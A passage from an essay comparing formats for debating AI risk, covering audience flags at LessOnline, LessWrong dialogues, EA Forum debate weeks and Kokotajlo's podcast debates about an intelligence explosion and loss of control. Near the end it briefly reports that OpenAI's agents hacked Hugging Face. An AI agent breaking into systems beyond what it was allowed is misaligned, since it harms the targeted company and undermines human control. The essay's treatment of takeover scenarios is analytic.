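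Habryka's control over the questions also meant that nobody could make up for his blind spots. Young suggests an app that would let the audience vote for questions and show them to the questioner, who would still decide what to ask. He would also like debaters to talk briefly beforehand, so that they don't spend the first 20 minutes finding out what they disagree about. The online reading group had already gone further by preparing a joint presentation with its critic.

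### Stopped by flags

On 6 June 2026 Shapira brought his show to LessOnline and copied the format of Jubilee's online series "Surrounded", in which one person sits in a ring of opponents who take turns challenging them. He defended three claims for 15 minutes each (Shapira, 2026). Challengers queued at the stage. Everyone in the audience had a flag, and once half had raised theirs, the producer called up the next challenger.

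Shapira's first claim was that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon. A challenger called Igor argued that developers use exponentially more electricity to train better AI, so a godlike one might need more power than the Earth has. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on only 20 watts. Igor asked whether anybody had discovered technology that efficient, and how soon it would arrive. Shapira thought current trends would get there quickly. Igor wanted to see the numbers, but didn't expect it before 2032. Shapira said 2032 was soon enough for him. Igor said "Sure" and started to continue, but the producer cut him off.

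Igor had been on stage for less than three minutes. Perhaps people raised their flags because he and Shapira had stopped disagreeing about the date. If so, the rule worked quite well. But Igor had also argued that humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, like a ball that is almost perfectly smooth, and Shapira never answered this. Nobody asked what "soon" meant until the third challenger did, and Shapira said he meant roughly the next ten years, though even 2050 would be "pretty soon". If he had said so at the start, Igor could have used his three minutes on the argument about smoothness.

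There were ten turns of roughly two to five minutes each, and flags ended six of them. This rule favors objections that sound good within a minute. An argument that needs several steps, or a dispute over definitions, is likely to bore half the audience before it makes progress. Young likes "Surrounded" but has noticed that the circle often removes good debaters because it disagrees with their particular arguments.

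The flags could remove only the challenger, not Shapira. A challenger called Ishan disputed the second claim, that developers won't align the first superintelligences. He said that an untrained AI starts out blank and asked for evidence that it would tend towards killing people. Shapira had just begun to answer when the flags went up and Ishan had to leave, so the audience never learned whether there was any evidence. Shapira told people not to take the flags personally, since some probably expressed impatience with his answers. A second colour of flag, meaning "answer the question", would have shown which ones did.

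The challengers in the queue had an advantage on the third claim. Shapira argued that even if every superintelligence obeyed its owner, the competition between them would kill everyone. William replied that the first company to build one would be perhaps a month ahead, and that its AI could use the month to prevent that competition. Shapira said that his claim assumed several powerful owners. Ishan, in his second turn, also questioned that assumption. Marius then told Shapira that he hadn't really answered William, and asked why he was entitled to an assumption that made his case easier. When pressed on whether one company would probably pull ahead, Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and "could go either way".

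It was his clearest admission of the session, and three challengers needed about nine minutes to get it. A lone guest might have given up after the first reply. Shapira also usually began by restating the challenger's argument, which he considers an important part of debating. This made it easier for the next person to see what he had left out.

Young describes a gentler way to measure boredom. The inventor Duncan Haldane built head-worn devices with a knob that turns a light green when the wearer is interested and red when they aren't. Young would give them to a few people with good taste and let the questioner decide how to respond to the lights. That would avoid cutting anyone off mid-sentence, but it again measures interest rather than whether an objection is correct.

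### Dialogues on LessWrong

Forums can instead slow an argument down. In 2023 LessWrong added a tool for writing dialogues, in which a few invited people talk in their own space and publish the result. *Announcing Dialogues* explains that someone in a dialogue is explaining their view to one particular person, whereas a post is a monologue and a comment section is open to everyone. The forum's team hoped this would make it easier for people to describe publicly how they see the world, in the detail they would normally give only in conversation. The MIRI conversations of 2021 had worked in much the same way.

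LessWrong then tried to help people find conversation partners. According to *New LessWrong feature*, the announcement of its matching page, users could tick the names of people they might like to talk to, and ticks were revealed only if they were mutual. This is a neat way to protect people's standing, because no one learns that they were turned down. The page also showed how often a user had agreed or disagreed with each candidate. But it drew the candidates from the writers the user had upvoted most over the previous 18 months, so it mainly helped people find opponents they already respected. Those conversations are likely to be good, but they are also the least likely to reach someone who thinks the whole community is mistaken.

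The Effective Altruism Forum adopted the tool as well. *Introducing Dialogues Donation Debate Week* tells users that they don't have to finish in one sitting, any participant can publish the finished dialogue, and all participants will be listed as co-authors. Shared authorship gives both people a reason to want the text to be good, whereas in a debate only one side can win. Someone who has been shown to be wrong can also take a few days to think about it and then concede gracefully.

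LessWrong promoted dialogues heavily. At an afternoon event in November 2023, the organisers helped people find topics. *Online Dialogues Party* (2023) announced prizes for the spookiest, most beautiful and "least wrong" dialogues and for the first one published, but none for changing one's mind. The tool doesn't seem to have caught on widely. A prediction market question, *In the 2024 LessWrong survey*, reports that only 20 percent of respondents to the forum's 2023 survey knew how to make a dialogue.

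### A week on a sliding scale

The Effective Altruism Forum's debate weeks involve far more people. The forum puts a statement at the top of its front page, above a line running from full disagreement to full agreement. Logged-in readers drag their picture to the point that matches their opinion and can move it during the week as they read posts on the topic. Toby Tremlett, who runs the weeks, lists the early topics in *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026). The first, in July 2024, was whether the welfare of AI systems should be a priority for effective altruists.

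Tremlett set targets before AI Welfare Debate Week, which hardly any debate organisers do. He wanted 50 participants and the equivalent of 25 people moving by a quarter of the scale. *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* reports that at least 558 people voted and that 53 of them, nearly one in ten, made at least one move that large.

The scale tracks each person's position, so it avoids the main faults of an Oxford-style vote count. But someone who read three posts before first voting may have changed their mind completely without the scale recording it, and the forum received many more first votes than changes. Someone who moved a long way and then moved back would still count among the 53. The total also doesn't show whether people came to care more or less about AI welfare.

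It is unclear which arguments changed readers' minds. Readers could name the post that had changed theirs, but only 30 did, and the second most influential post they named was Tremlett's announcement of the event.

Some voters may have moved their pictures because comments led them to reinterpret the statement, without changing their beliefs about AI. The statement counted something as a priority if it received 5 percent of the movement's unrestricted money and talent. Readers pointed out that "unrestricted" was ambiguous, that 5 percent might be too much for a mere priority, and that the statement gave no time period. In *tobytrem's Quick takes*, Tremlett agreed that the missing time period was an oversight, but he kept the wording because 340 people had already voted.

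Showing voters' pictures brings back the problem of status. In October 2024 the forum debated whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. The philosopher Richard Chappell was surprised to feel slightly uncomfortable voting for animal welfare, because he thought of himself as a global health person. In *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week*, he wonders whether he was subconsciously treating the vote as "an implicit affiliational exercise". Another user defended public votes because people could refer to them when looking for funding or a new career. But if votes might affect who gets a grant, people have a reason to be careful about where they place their pictures. The forum could show everyone the distribution of votes and let each voter decide whether to attach a name.

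weeatquince (2024), in *weeatquince's Quick takes*, raised a different worry about the same week. Animal charities depend more on effective altruists for money, so their staff had a stronger incentive to write posts, and readers might see more arguments for that side. The 564 votes averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, well towards animal welfare. People who added comments to their votes averaged 0.72, so those who spoke up were hardly more favourable than everyone else. This doesn't settle the matter, because the people who wrote the long posts may have been a different group, and their posts may have influenced all the voters.

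### Where 2026 voters ended up

After the first debate week, Tremlett concluded that future statements should be unambiguous. The forum's users chose the topic for the week of 23–29 March 2026, and the statement was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". In that week's discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), he left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined because he expected their meaning to be among the cruxes.

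This made the votes hard to interpret. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought the statement could mean either that whatever makes AI go well for people also makes it go well for animals, or that animals tend to do well in the futures where people do. He placed himself near the middle as a compromise between the two readings. Michael Dickens considered voting for the exact middle for a different reason. He put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70 percent, which was how the poll defined "probably". Jim Buhler voted for 0 percent agreement but explained that he didn't believe the opposite either. He thought nobody should rely on any answer.

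The scale also had no labels for the first few hours, so it wasn't clear which end meant agreement. Anyone who guessed wrong and corrected their vote later would appear to have changed their mind.

The comments are more informative than the scale. Adam Kruger first voted for slight agreement, on the assumption that AI would speed up the development of cultured meat. He moved to slight disagreement after reflecting that two centuries of technology had been very good for people and terrible for farmed animals. The change was small, but readers can check his reason for it. Another user, Steven Rouk, saw a modest majority for disagreement in the final distribution, with one cluster of people who mostly disagreed and another who slightly agreed. Without the earlier votes, the distribution doesn't show how many people changed their position.

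Leaving the terms open did help some users find what they disagreed about. Tristan Katz argued that the answer should depend on wild animals, because most animals are wild. Aidan Kankyoku replied that if people settle other planets, they are more likely to take factory farms than nature. Katz doubted that a civilisation able to do that would still use anything as inefficient as livestock, and thought it would need ecosystems. Another user pointed out that the question depends on how many animals there will be in the future, not how many are alive today. Users could then argue about whether space settlers would farm animals, which is a narrower question than the original.

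Tremlett reserved two hours on the Thursday for invited participants to answer questions in the comments, much as Katja Grace had set a time for her *Superintelligence* group. He also reminded users that they could add small polls to their comments to find cruxes. EA Forum's *Polls* (2025) explains that the forum had introduced do-it-yourself polls in April 2025. Any reader can now use one to test whether a supposed crux divides people.

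### Kokotajlo's opponents

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued about the same question in several of these formats. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. Kapoor (his opponent at The Curve) and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society slowly, as electricity did.

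In 2025 Kokotajlo debated Narayanan on the podcast Limitless, whose two hosts moderated. According to the running order in Limitless' *AI DEBATE*, they spent about 25 minutes on whether AI is a normal technology, then discussed the difference between capability and power and whether the danger is manageable or existential. They turned to what AI would be like in 2030 only after 55 minutes, and spent 12 minutes on it. People can argue about the word "normal" for a long time without disagreeing about any event. A list of predictions for 2030 would have shown where Kokotajlo and Narayanan expected different things. Young's debaters at The Curve were also slow to get to the point.

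Jane Street, which hosted the 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about an intelligence explosion, planned a panel on the same subject in San Francisco in October 2026. A September advertisement on Patel's podcast listed Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla as panelists and Ron Minsky as host, but mentioned no motion or vote. It is unclear whether the panel took place.

Kokotajlo and Erdil met on Patel's podcast in November. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical than Kokotajlo of a sudden explosion. The host writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that he had thought it would be a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he expected.

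Kokotajlo immediately corrected Patel's introduction of him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He said he did not expect everyone to be dead by then, but he thought that unless the AI companies slowed down a great deal, people would probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals.

The main disagreement was about what Erdil called a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems use it more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems. This loop might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence for such a long-lasting loop was weak and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully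 automated in 2027.

### Agreeing without changing your mind

According to Patel, both men accepted that the difference between these probabilities wasn't huge. They thought that in either case the world needs a sensible plan, and the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. But they disagreed about some of the implications, and Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development.

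The idea of a crux helps explain this. Suppose a serious plan is worth making if the chance of an explosion is above 5 percent, but pausing immediately is worthwhile only if it is above 40 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent would agree about planning but disagree about pausing, so their difference in forecasts is a crux only for the decision about pausing. A debate on whether an explosion is coming would have hidden their agreement about planning.

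Nothing in Patel's summary shows that either guest changed his mind, but Patel changed his own mind about them. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Igor and Shapira compared dates, and again in the March debate week, when Buhler asked Wildeford whether his view left out wild animals. Wildeford said no, and Buhler replied that in that case he had no objection.

Discovering agreement can easily be mistaken for persuasion. For example, Erdil might put the chance of an explosion at 20 percent and arrive thinking that Kokotajlo puts it at 90. If he learns that Kokotajlo's figure is 55, the gap he sees between them falls from 70 points to 35, although neither forecast has changed. To distinguish the two, a host could ask each guest beforehand for their own probability and a guess at the other's. If the guesses improve and the probabilities stay the same, the guests have understood each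 other better. If a guest's own probability changes, the conversation may have changed their view of AI. This would take about two minutes, and Patel already asks for much of the information.

Understanding an opponent still saves people from spending years arguing against views nobody holds, and it helps them find where they can work together. They learn much less about the world from it, because two people who have read the same forecasts and know the same researchers may agree and both be wrong.

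Their remaining disagreement is also much easier to score than the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The result, due in about two years, will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to one if this happens and Erdil by at least 1.6 to one if it doesn't. Kokotajlo's prediction for 2027 is superintelligence, while Erdil's is AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

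The clearest admissions at this year's Curve were made outside the debates. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pariser heard the leader of an AI company say the hack had substantially increased his concern that the companies would lose control. After listening to a rival's alignment plan, someone at another leading company told Pariser, with some disappointment, that it was basically the same as their own and that nobody had a reasonable plan for more than 14 months ahead.

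Much of the conference followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Both remarks fit Young's diagnosis, since company leaders and staff would find them hard to make under their own names in front of a crowd. But the first speaker changed his mind only after an actual attack, and nobody can hold him to what he said because he is anonymous.
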